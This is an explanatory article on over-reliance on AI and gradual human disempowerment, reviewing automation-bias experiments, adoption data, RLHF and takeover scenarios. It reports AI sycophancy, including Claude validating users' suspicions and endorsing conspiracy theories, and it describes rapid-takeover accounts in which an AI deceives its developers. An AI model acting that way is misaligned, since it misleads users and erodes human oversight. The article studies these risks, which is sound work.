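# Human disempowerment and over-reliance on AI

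## What over-reliance and disempowerment mean

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting or depending on an AI system's output more than its reliability in the case at hand justifies. Disempowerment means that people lose the ability to command resources or to influence outcomes that matter to them. Researchers link the two through a series of smaller losses. A person who stops checking an AI system's advice may lose the skill to check it. An organisation full of such people may become unable to overrule the system, and a society of such organisations might be unable to change course even if most of its members wanted to. Experiments and workplace data provide evidence about the early losses in this series, but the case for the later ones still rests mostly on argument.

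### From use to dependence

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system for reading chest scans. At first its radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, merely use the system, reading every scan themselves and looking at its answer afterwards. After some months of good results, they start to rely on it, acting on its answer without reading the scan themselves, which is sensible for most scans. Reliance becomes over-reliance when a radiologist signs off the system's "no abnormality" result for a child, even though the system was trained on scans of adults and does poorly on children. If a shadow was plainly visible on the image and the radiologist still followed the system, psychologists would call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong.

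Over-reliance depends on whether a person had good reason to trust the system, even if its answer turned out to be right. A doctor who accepts a correct reading of a scan is still over-relying if the system hadn't proved reliable on that kind of scan. If it had proved reliable and the reading was wrong, the doctor was unlucky.

Five years on, the hospital employs fewer radiologists, and the younger ones have read few scans unaided. This is deskilling, which means that people lose an ability or never acquire it because a machine does the work that would exercise it. When the system goes down one morning, the department can't clear its queue. The hospital now depends on the system, meaning it can't do the work to an acceptable standard without it. Dependence and over-reliance can each occur without the other. Every hospital depends on electricity, but few people would say that hospitals trust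 electricity too much. A veteran radiologist who accepts a bad answer without checking it on a busy Friday over-relies on the system, but doesn't depend on it if they can still read the scan well unaided.

Now suppose the vendor changes the threshold at which the system reports a finding, and the system then misses more early cancers. Some of the doctors suspect this, but nobody on the staff can demonstrate it. No rival product works with the hospital's records, and the hospital cannot afford to go back to its old way of working. It keeps its legal right to switch the system off but has no practical way to do so. Human oversight, meaning a person's ability to understand, question, correct and stop what an AI system does, then exists in name only.

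*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might end or cripple civilisation, describes the same gap at the largest scale, where people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. It also cautions that dependence does not necessarily produce disempowerment. A hospital could depend on software for decades and stay in charge if it had its own experts, a second supplier and a right to inspect the software. Disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of getting it back, and the second condition is far harder to establish. The analysis scores "human agency" from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence), but a single score does not show how that influence is spread among people, so a society could score well even if most of its members decided nothing.

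"Disempowerment" can also describe something on a much smaller scale. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) applies "situational disempowerment" to moments when a person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

### Why the coffee arrives

Despite its troubles, the invented hospital still treats patients because patients and insurers pay it to. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what keeps much larger systems, such as economies and states, serving people. They use "alignment" to mean the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. The word usually describes AI systems, but they also apply it to institutions.

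Kulveit and colleagues use coffee as an example. A consumer in a rich country can reliably buy a cup because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, mostly out of self-interest, keep a long supply chain going. The chain serves consumers because they have money, and most of them have money mainly because they can do useful work. People therefore both do the economy's work and buy what it produces. Kulveit and colleagues put US consumer spending at around 70% of gross domestic product, and the labour share, the fraction of national income paid to people for their work, at around 60% for over a century. They admit that the example is simplified and that real coffee markets have monopolies and other faults.

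People keep such systems aligned in two ways. In explicit alignment, people steer institutions on purpose by voting, buying or striking. A coffee drinker does this by boycotting a brand over how it treats its pickers, or by voting for stricter labour law. Implicit alignment requires no intention. Institutions serve people because they depend on people's work and cooperation, so the drinker contributes just by working and spending the wages. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment matters more and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it. The coffee example probably makes implicit alignment look a little too strong, since pensioners and children get their drinks without working, through savings, families and public money.

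If machines took over the growing, shipping and serving, the drinker would no longer get money from wages. The effects could be mild or severe.

- **Relative disempowerment:** people stay well off but lose their share of influence. The drinker still buys coffee, perhaps better coffee, with dividends or a payment from the state, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions about what the economy produces.
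- **Absolute disempowerment:** people can no longer secure even basic needs. Businesses run by AI might, for instance, outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice for the people living through it, because output would grow, most people might be richer than their parents, and the usual economic statistics would look excellent.

### Takeovers, coups and slow losses

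The gradual disempowerment hypothesis, named in the title of a paper by Kulveit and colleagues, is that replacing people with AI in many small steps could lead to a permanent loss of human influence, without any sudden takeover. Most earlier writing on catastrophic AI risk described a faster process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, attributes accounts in which AI systems rapidly seize control to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, among others. In a typical version, a system with its own goals deceives its developers until it is strong enough to act.

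*Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that humans could gradually lose power even if developers prevent AI from scheming or seeking power, and the systems follow human directions throughout. In the invented hospital, nobody plotted and the software did more or less what its makers built it to do, so a laboratory test for deceptive models would have found nothing wrong.

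A separate worry is that a small group of people could use AI soldiers, police or officials to take over a state. The machines would then serve that group rather than the public. Kulveit and colleagues note that much of the existing debate concerns such concentration of power, and add the possibility that a great deal of power passes to AI systems at the expense of humans in general. One way to tell the two cases apart is by who could still change course. A handful of people could after a coup, but nobody could at the end of a gradual disempowerment, including those who nominally own the machines.

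In practice, these categories overlap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks into misuse by people, misalignment of AI systems, and systemic risks that no single actor intends, and it places both concentration of power and overdependence in the systemic group. That grouping seems defensible, since 80,000 Hours expects some companies and governments to gain considerable power in the early stages of gradual disempowerment, and for everyone else it may matter little whether the person at the top is still in control. Gradual disempowerment might also make a rapid form more likely, by leaving people unable to cope when automated systems fail or act against them.

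### How the idea developed

Fiction was the first to describe the dangers of over-reliance on machines. In E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground cells while a world-spanning Machine supplies their air, food and conversation. When it begins to break down, no one understands it well enough to repair it. Forster contributed the idea that lost know-how could cause a catastrophe without anyone intending harm.

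In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that people can lose effective control of a machine simply by being slower than it is, since their criticism may come long after it could have helped. He compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. An off switch is little use to people who learn too late that they should have pressed it. Wiener also observed that automation leaves designers and operators without an understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions. He cited draughts-playing programs that already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning.

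In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning is good at pursuing whatever people can measure over short periods, such as the number of reported crimes, and much less good at pursuing what they actually want, such as less crime. As the tools improved, measurable goals would increasingly take priority, and human reasoning would lose its influence over society's direction. People really would get richer for a while, and there might be no single moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

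In a 2023 taxonomy of societal-scale risks, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a "production web", in which companies automate their management, trade increasingly with one another, and expand production that drifts away from human needs. So many firms and machines contribute that no single one is responsible. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, discusses "enfeeblement", which affects individuals. When machines do most of the work, people have less reason to acquire knowledge and skills, and so become less able to take the work back.

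Kulveit and colleagues then joined these strands into one argument about the economy, culture and the state, in which people who lose influence over one find it harder to defend their influence over the others. They also concluded that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this. By October 2026 the idea had reached general news, in Shaun Raviv's CBS News article *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

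### How widely people use AI now

In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a running set of survey results. A year earlier, the figures were 45%, 23% and 10%, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. Daily use grew by more than half in that year, while the share using AI at least a few times a year grew by less than a fifth, so existing users are increasing their use faster than new users are starting. In technology companies, 44% of employees use AI every day.

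Businesses report lower figures. According to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), the Census Bureau's latest business survey found that 25.0% of US establishments use AI and 28.2% expect to use it within six months. The 25.0% figure is clearly higher than the 17% to 20% that the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported for December 2025 to May 2026. Figures from before November 2025 aren't comparable, because the Bureau broadened its question that month to cover AI in any business function.

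A quarter of businesses and half of employees can both be using AI, because most businesses are small and large ones adopt AI more often. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, but 32% did when it weighted each firm by its number of employees. Some of the remaining gap may come from people who use a chatbot at work even though their employer hasn't adopted AI. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the same 18% of firms with a survey in which about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI (the kind that produces text or images) for work.

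Heavy AI use is concentrated in a small group of workers. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 adults in summer 2026 for *AI and Time at Work* (2026) and found that 45% of workers use AI for their work at least monthly. Only 9% of workers said it saves them eight hours a week or more, but they account for over half of all hours saved. If dependence is forming anywhere, it is probably among these workers, and it will not show up in a national average.

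All of these figures measure use, so they don't distinguish workers who check every answer from those who check none, or show who could still do the job without the tool. The nearest evidence is indirect. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in mental effort. Gallup found in May 2026 that only 14% of employees whose organisations have brought in AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. On these numbers, most American workplaces could still manage without AI.

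### Training on human ratings, and what alignment means

Most of these workers use an AI assistant built on a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train the model to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of writing. This gives it wide knowledge and fluent prose, but it may answer a question with more questions, since text often continues that way. Developers therefore train it next on examples of good answers.

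Then come the ratings. People look at two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. From many thousands of such choices the developers train a second program, the reward model, to give every answer a score *r*, such that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would choose:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean each answer should get half the choices, and a two-point lead means answer A should get about 88% of them. The assistant then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant's numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers also use other signals, such as automatic checks on whether a program runs or a sum is correct, and ratings by other AI models.

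The weakness of training on ratings is that a rating records what the rater liked at the time. Christiano contrasts persuading a person with helping that person figure out what is true, and a rater who cannot check an answer may be unable to tell the two apart. An assistant trained on such ratings can become sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. A radiologist who rated the scan-reading system by how convincing its explanations sounded would be training it to give convincing explanations, whether or not they were correct.

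For a single AI system, alignment most often means intent alignment, where the system tries to do what its user or operator wants. Many researchers also want corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for the system. Neither guarantees alignment in the wider sense that Kulveit and colleagues apply to institutions. The invented hospital's managers could ask for faster readings, then lower staffing costs, then fewer second opinions. An obedient, correctable system would help with every request, until no one left at the hospital could tell when it needed correcting.

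## Why people accept AI advice they should question

Checking an AI system's answer takes time, and the answer is usually right, so someone who stops checking may be making a sensible decision, at least from their own point of view. They over-rely on the system if they also stop checking the answers that need it, and most people find it hard to tell which answers those are.

### When checking stops paying

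Suppose an accountant uses an AI system to sort a firm's expenses into tax categories, and the system is right in 95 of 100 cases. She spends six minutes checking each answer and catches half of the errors, because the other half look plausible to her. A hundred checks take ten hours and prevent 2.5 errors, which is four hours of checking per error prevented. Then the vendor improves the system to 99% accuracy. The same ten hours now prevent only 0.5 errors, which is twenty hours per error prevented.

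If an uncaught error takes ten hours to put right, she should check everything with the old system and nothing with the new one. In general, a check is worth making when

$$e \times d \times L > c$$

where *e* is the share of answers that are wrong, *d* is the chance that a check catches an error, *L* is the loss from an error that slips through, and *c* is the cost of the check. For the accountant, the left side is 15 minutes with the old system and 3 minutes with the new one, against a check that costs six.

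Her decision to stop checking is reasonable for her own cases, because the new system leaves one error per hundred without any checking, whereas the old one left 2.5 even after all her work. The decision looks worse once many other people use the same system. Human accountants make different mistakes from one another, but a million users of one AI system may all receive the same wrong answer to the same question. If ten of them checked it, each with an independent one-in-two chance of catching the error, at least one would almost certainly notice and could warn the rest. But each user considers only the ten hours they would spend checking, so nobody has much reason to do it.

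The average accuracy can also mislead her. A system might be right 99.9% of the time on routine expenses and 70% of the time on the 3% that are unusual, and still be right 99% of the time overall. Checking a hundred unusual expenses would prevent 15 errors, so she should keep checking them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer more to AI when its answers are harder to verify.

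### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Researchers can rarely observe whether a person had good reason to trust a system, so they usually measure over-reliance by counting how often people accept wrong advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, says the typical definition includes both accepting wrong advice and handing a decision to AI when that is inappropriate. Under-reliance is the opposite, rejecting advice that was right. Because this measure counts people who had good reason to accept advice that turned out to be wrong, the rates are a better guide to how a group behaves than to whether any one person was careless.

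*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors in 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, an assistant that searches medical literature and cites its sources, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician failed to adopt the right answer 36% of the time, and when the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 35% of the time. The physicians still gained overall, because CORA was the one that was right in 171 of these cases and the physician in only 48.

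When physicians thought a cited source supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. These numbers are small. The physicians also judged the sources themselves, so those who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined to see support.

Letting people verify an AI's work can make them much less likely to distrust correct advice but only slightly less likely to trust incorrect advice. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians distrusted correct outputs 52.9% of the time when the model only reasoned, but 4.6% of the time when an agentic version used tools whose work they could verify. They trusted incorrect outputs 27.4% of the time with the first model and 23.9% with the agentic version.

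### Automation bias before and after chatbots

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. It highlights an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

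Other specialists have proved harder to sway. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found automation bias in its purest form in about 7% of cases. The pathologists were reluctant to accept any suggestion that contradicted their first assessment, even a correct one. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors more severe. Committing to their own answer first may have protected the pathologists from bad advice, but it would also have made them less likely to accept good advice.

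A language model can argue for its answer, unlike a mammography system. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people adjust to an assistant's track record. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

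When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%, which Jones and colleagues treat as no real difference. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. In terms of the accountant's decision, participants without feedback could not estimate *e*, so they assumed it was low.

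The questions were deliberately hard. In a trial run, people scored 47% on them, slightly worse than guessing, so few participants could have caught the errors by thinking harder. People checking work in their own field would probably do better, but they may also wait much longer for feedback, which these participants got within minutes. An accountant, for example, might wait two years to hear from the tax office.

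Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied a different safeguard, the option of not answering. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the AI system they used was almost always wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. Across the conditions with no cash incentive, people were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average was 29.6 on a 100-point scale without AI and 75.9 with it.

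Accuracy fell well below what people managed alone, so some participants must have dropped answers they had right or could have worked out. This weakens the objection that they behaved reasonably, even though chatbots are usually more accurate about films than their users and nobody told the participants that this one wasn't.

Small cash incentives helped a little. Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants ten cents for a right answer, charged them ten cents for a wrong one, and charged nothing for declining, so answering made sense only for people who thought they were more likely right than wrong. Participants with AI had an average confidence of 73.5, so answering made sense to them. But they were correct 17% of the time and lost about six cents a question, compared with about one cent for those without AI. In two later experiments that reminded people of the stakes at every question,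 those with AI declined more often, but still only 7% or 8% of the time. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

Over-relying on an AI system would also improve people's results if the system is usually right. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and secretly varied whether the AI assistant was accurate. Compared with people working alone, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", and neither time pressure nor payment with feedback removed it. If the overall effect is the average of these two, weighted by how often the assistant is right, people who surrender would do better than people working alone whenever it is right more than about 38%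 of the time, and would gain 23 points if it is right 95% of the time. A person could over-rely for years and see their results improve, which may be why the habit is so hard to break.

### Do explanations and warnings help?

Explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's wrong answers, even though they give people something to check. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. When a language model explained its answer without listing sources, participants were correct 78.2% of the time if the model was right and 17.2% if it was wrong. Explanations also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

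Experts may benefit more than other people from explanations of AI advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a plain diagnosis. Part of the 7.2-point gap may come from better advice, since the model was right in 80% of cases when it explained its steps and 75% when it did not. Radiologists who saw a list of possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, were not clearly more accurate than those without AI. Explanations probably help readers who know enough to find the faulty step, and mostly just reassure other readers.

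Many chatbots always display a warning that they can make mistakes. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of such disclaimers in finance and medicine, suggests that they may fail because people stop noticing a sentence that appears under every answer, and because some may take it as a sign of honesty and trust the answer more. A warning attached to every answer also doesn't help an accountant decide which expenses to check.

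Training people to be careful also has limits. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. About 70% did. Those who received suggestions containing planted serious errors scored significantly lower in diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free ones. Because the comparison group got good advice, the difference reflects both the harm of bad suggestions and the lost benefit of good ones.

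Warnings about particular answers have worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training received ChatGPT's recommendations for six cases, with serious errors planted in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the general figure and the traffic light together, so their separate effects are unknown.

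Checking the answers that the traffic light flags can prevent more errors than checking the same number at random. Suppose the light flagged a tenth of the answers from the accountant's 99% accurate system as doubtful, and those contained four-fifths of the system's errors. A hundred checks on flagged answers would prevent four errors, eight times as many as a hundred random checks. The gain would be smaller if the models that produce the ratings tended to make the same mistakes as the model they rate.

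### Situational disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

All of these experiments used questions with a known answer. People also ask chatbots whether a partner is manipulative, or what to text an ex, and nobody tells them the correct answer afterwards. Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud examined such conversations in *Who's in Charge?*, using a random sample of 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they wrote the paper.

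Researchers looked for three ways a conversation with an AI assistant could lead to situational disempowerment. One of their examples is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. In reality distortion, the assistant leads this person to believe, wrongly, that the forest is degraded scrubland. In value judgment distortion, the person knows the facts but adopts the assistant's view of how much a forest matters. In action distortion, the person still cares about the forest but sends an official comment, drafted by the assistant, that doesn't express their position.

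Losing a skill is not always disempowering. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is just as able to act on their values.

Sharma and colleagues protected users' privacy by having AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each kind of distortion in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, an assistant that let a wrong statistic pass would be rated mild, and one that agreed with a user that the government was plotting against them would be rated severe.

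| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | about 1 in 2,100 | none detected |
| Action | about 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

The last column covers conversations with moderate as well as severe potential, so the figure for action is as high as the severe rate beside it. Mild cases were far more common, with each kind occurring in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations.

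The risk of distortion varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. (A chart that Anthropic published with its own summary puts this nearer 9.5%.) The figure was around 5% for healthcare and wellness, and below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations. An overall average therefore understates the risk to someone who uses a chatbot mainly to talk about their marriage.

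Rates were also higher when users were in distress or emotionally attached to the assistant, depended on it daily, or treated it as an authority. About 1 in 300 conversations contained signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

To test the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales (the three distortions and these four conditions), which gave 350 ratings. Opus matched the person exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time, which is decent agreement on a subjective question. But the severe cases, 0.076% of the sample, number only about 1,140. If Opus wrongly marked as severe even one in 150 of the 110,233 conversations it rated, most of those cases would be mistakes, and a test on 50 conversations cannot rule out an error rate that small. The rates could also be too low, because the first filter removed about 12% of the conversations that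 should have counted as moderate or severe for some distortion. The broad pattern across topics is therefore more reliable than the exact rates.

### From potential to actual harm

A conversation has disempowerment potential if it could plausibly distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. Sharma and colleagues compare it with a visit to a doctor. Most doctors don't disempower their patients, but they could, because they control prescriptions and much of what patients know about their illness.

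Signs of actual harm had to appear in the conversation. Some users cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of conspiracy theories the assistant had endorsed. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back upset, saying things like "it wasn't me".

The researchers think their figures probably understate the rate of actual harm. A user who regrets sending a message may never return to the conversation to say so. A user who has adopted a false belief usually doesn't know it's false, and most of those identified went on believing. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they would miss harm that built up over months. These are good reasons to expect undercounting, but it isn't certain, because the researchers checked their tests for actual harm against only a handful of confirmed examples, and any false alarms would raise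 the rates.

Claude seldom had to pressure users into accepting its advice. In conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, in which Claude confirmed what the user already suspected. It rarely made things up outright. Users mostly asked for the kind of response they received, with questions such as "am I wrong?" or requests for the exact words to send, and few pushed back.

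This kind of sycophancy makes people less inclined to check an answer. People tend to double-check answers that surprise them, but an answer that agrees with them feels like a second opinion, even if the assistant has only restated their view more confidently. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success when an adviser tried to change someone's mind.

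### Approval as a training signal

Sharma and colleagues looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. An assistant trained to win such ratings could therefore give more answers with this potential, and users would like it better as a result.

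Moderate or severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations over that year. The increase appeared even within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain it. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. For instance, as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users may leave ratings to complain about failed tasks, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of those rated.

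Developers don't train models directly on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the researchers also tested a preference model, which section one called a reward model. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering answer, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model choose the best from larger and larger batches. If it had favoured disempowering answers, it would have chosen them more often as the batches grew. Their share changed little, which suggests that the model had no strong preference for or against them, though it sometimes chose one when a better answer was available. Training on this model's choices would probably neither worsen nor reduce the problem much, which is less alarming than the raw ratings imply.

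Sharma and colleagues also raise a rival explanation for the high ratings, that many people want to defer. Deferring isn't harmful in itself. Someone who dreads writing condolence letters, and sends an AI-drafted one that says what they mean, has lost nothing by their own standards. An assistant that kept returning the decision to them would be irritating, and they might be right to rate it poorly.

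The ratings can't show which explanation is right. They fell below average when users had apparently acted on Claude's words and regretted it, but the researchers identified many of those cases by the users' expressions of regret, so low ratings were almost certain. The low ratings are therefore weak evidence that people approve of deferring only until they see the results. Users who had taken up false beliefs kept giving high ratings, as one would expect of people who don't know they have been misled.

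A better test would ask the same people some weeks later whether they still stood by what they had believed or sent. If most of them did, the desire to defer would explain much of the pattern. Anthropic already argues that reducing sycophancy will not be enough, because users often hand over their judgment willingly. But people who defer willingly still need to notice when the advice is wrong, and someone who asks for a script every evening gets little practice at that.

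## How skills fade when AI does the work

Someone who has handed a task to AI for months and then does it badly without AI may have lost the skill. A beginner may never have learned it, which some researchers call never-skilling. Others still have the skill but give up sooner when a problem gets hard. A single test taken without AI can't show which of these explains a poor result, and each explanation needs its own kind of evidence.

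To show that AI made experts lose a skill, researchers would have to measure the same experts' unaided work before and after they used AI, and compare it with the work of similar experts who never used it. They would also have to repeat the test some time after removing the AI. If a doctor's performance returns to normal within a week, the doctor had probably got out of the habit of looking carefully rather than lost the skill.

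To show never-skilling, researchers would need to randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI, then test everyone without it weeks or months later. To show that people give up sooner, they would need to record attempts separately from successes. The best studies so far do some of this, but most of the randomised ones test people immediately after the AI is removed.

### Fifteen minutes of help

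*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, either alone or with a GPT-5 assistant. The assistant already had each solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so anyone who pressed "skip" was choosing not to try.

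| Experiment | Solved after AI help | Solved without AI help | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. People who couldn't do fractions were excluded if they worked alone, but those with the assistant could stay in by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it. In the worst case, where everyone removed would have failed all three final problems, both full groups would average about 55% and the gap would disappear. The first experiment therefore can't establish much by itself.

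The second experiment fixed this by giving everyone three easy problems before the AI appeared and basing the exclusions on those. This removed 12% of one group and 13% of the other. The group without AI also got a sidebar of worked solutions, which was removed at the same time as the assistant so that both groups lost something. The gap in solving shrank to six points but remained statistically significant. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, it was seven points. The difference in skipping could easily be due to chance (P = 0.24).

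In the third experiment, participants answered five multiple-choice questions about pairs of short texts, then three more without help. Here the differences in both solving and skipping were significant. Any answer given within five seconds counted as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that fast.

These results aren't evidence of a lost skill, because people don't forget how to multiply fractions in 15 minutes. Some of the gap may exist because people without AI had warmed up by working through a set of problems by hand, including one of the three final fraction problems. Liu and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Unaided work may feel slow and tiring to people who have just watched AI finish in seconds, and people who never struggle alone may not find out what they can do. The experiments didn't test either explanation, or whether the effect lasts until the next day.

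Users who asked the AI for answers did worse than those who asked for hints. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. This doesn't show that hints are harmless, because participants chose how to use the assistant and those who ask for hints may be more motivated.

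The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used the assistant at all, show how much that choice could matter. By their account, they had worked much as the group without AI did, yet they solved 89% of the final problems, compared with that group's 77%. AI help can't explain that difference, which is as large as the one between the people who took answers and the people who took hints. All the groups had scored similarly on the three easy fraction problems, but those are a poor test of determination. To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign some people an assistant that holds back answers.

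### Students and programmers who never learn

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of AI-assisted maths practice in a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial ran in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms. Four 90-minute sessions covered around 15% of the term's mathematics. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with GPT Tutor, which had safeguards to stop it from simply giving answers.

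Once the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than students who had never had it. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely removed this harm. Bastani and colleagues think that students with GPT Base had used it as a crutch during practice. Because the trial was randomised, its comparison of the two versions is much better evidence than the comparison in Liu and colleagues' study between people who took hints and people who took answers. But avoiding harm doesn't necessarily mean that GPT Tutor taught students more than a textbook would.

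AI help can also improve learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) randomly assigned 274 people algebra or statistics problems with no hints, hints by human tutors or hints by ChatGPT. Only the ChatGPT hints produced a statistically significant gain over no help, though they weren't significantly better than the human ones. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of online mentoring for disadvantaged students, concludes that AI can support learning when it is designed not to supply answers.

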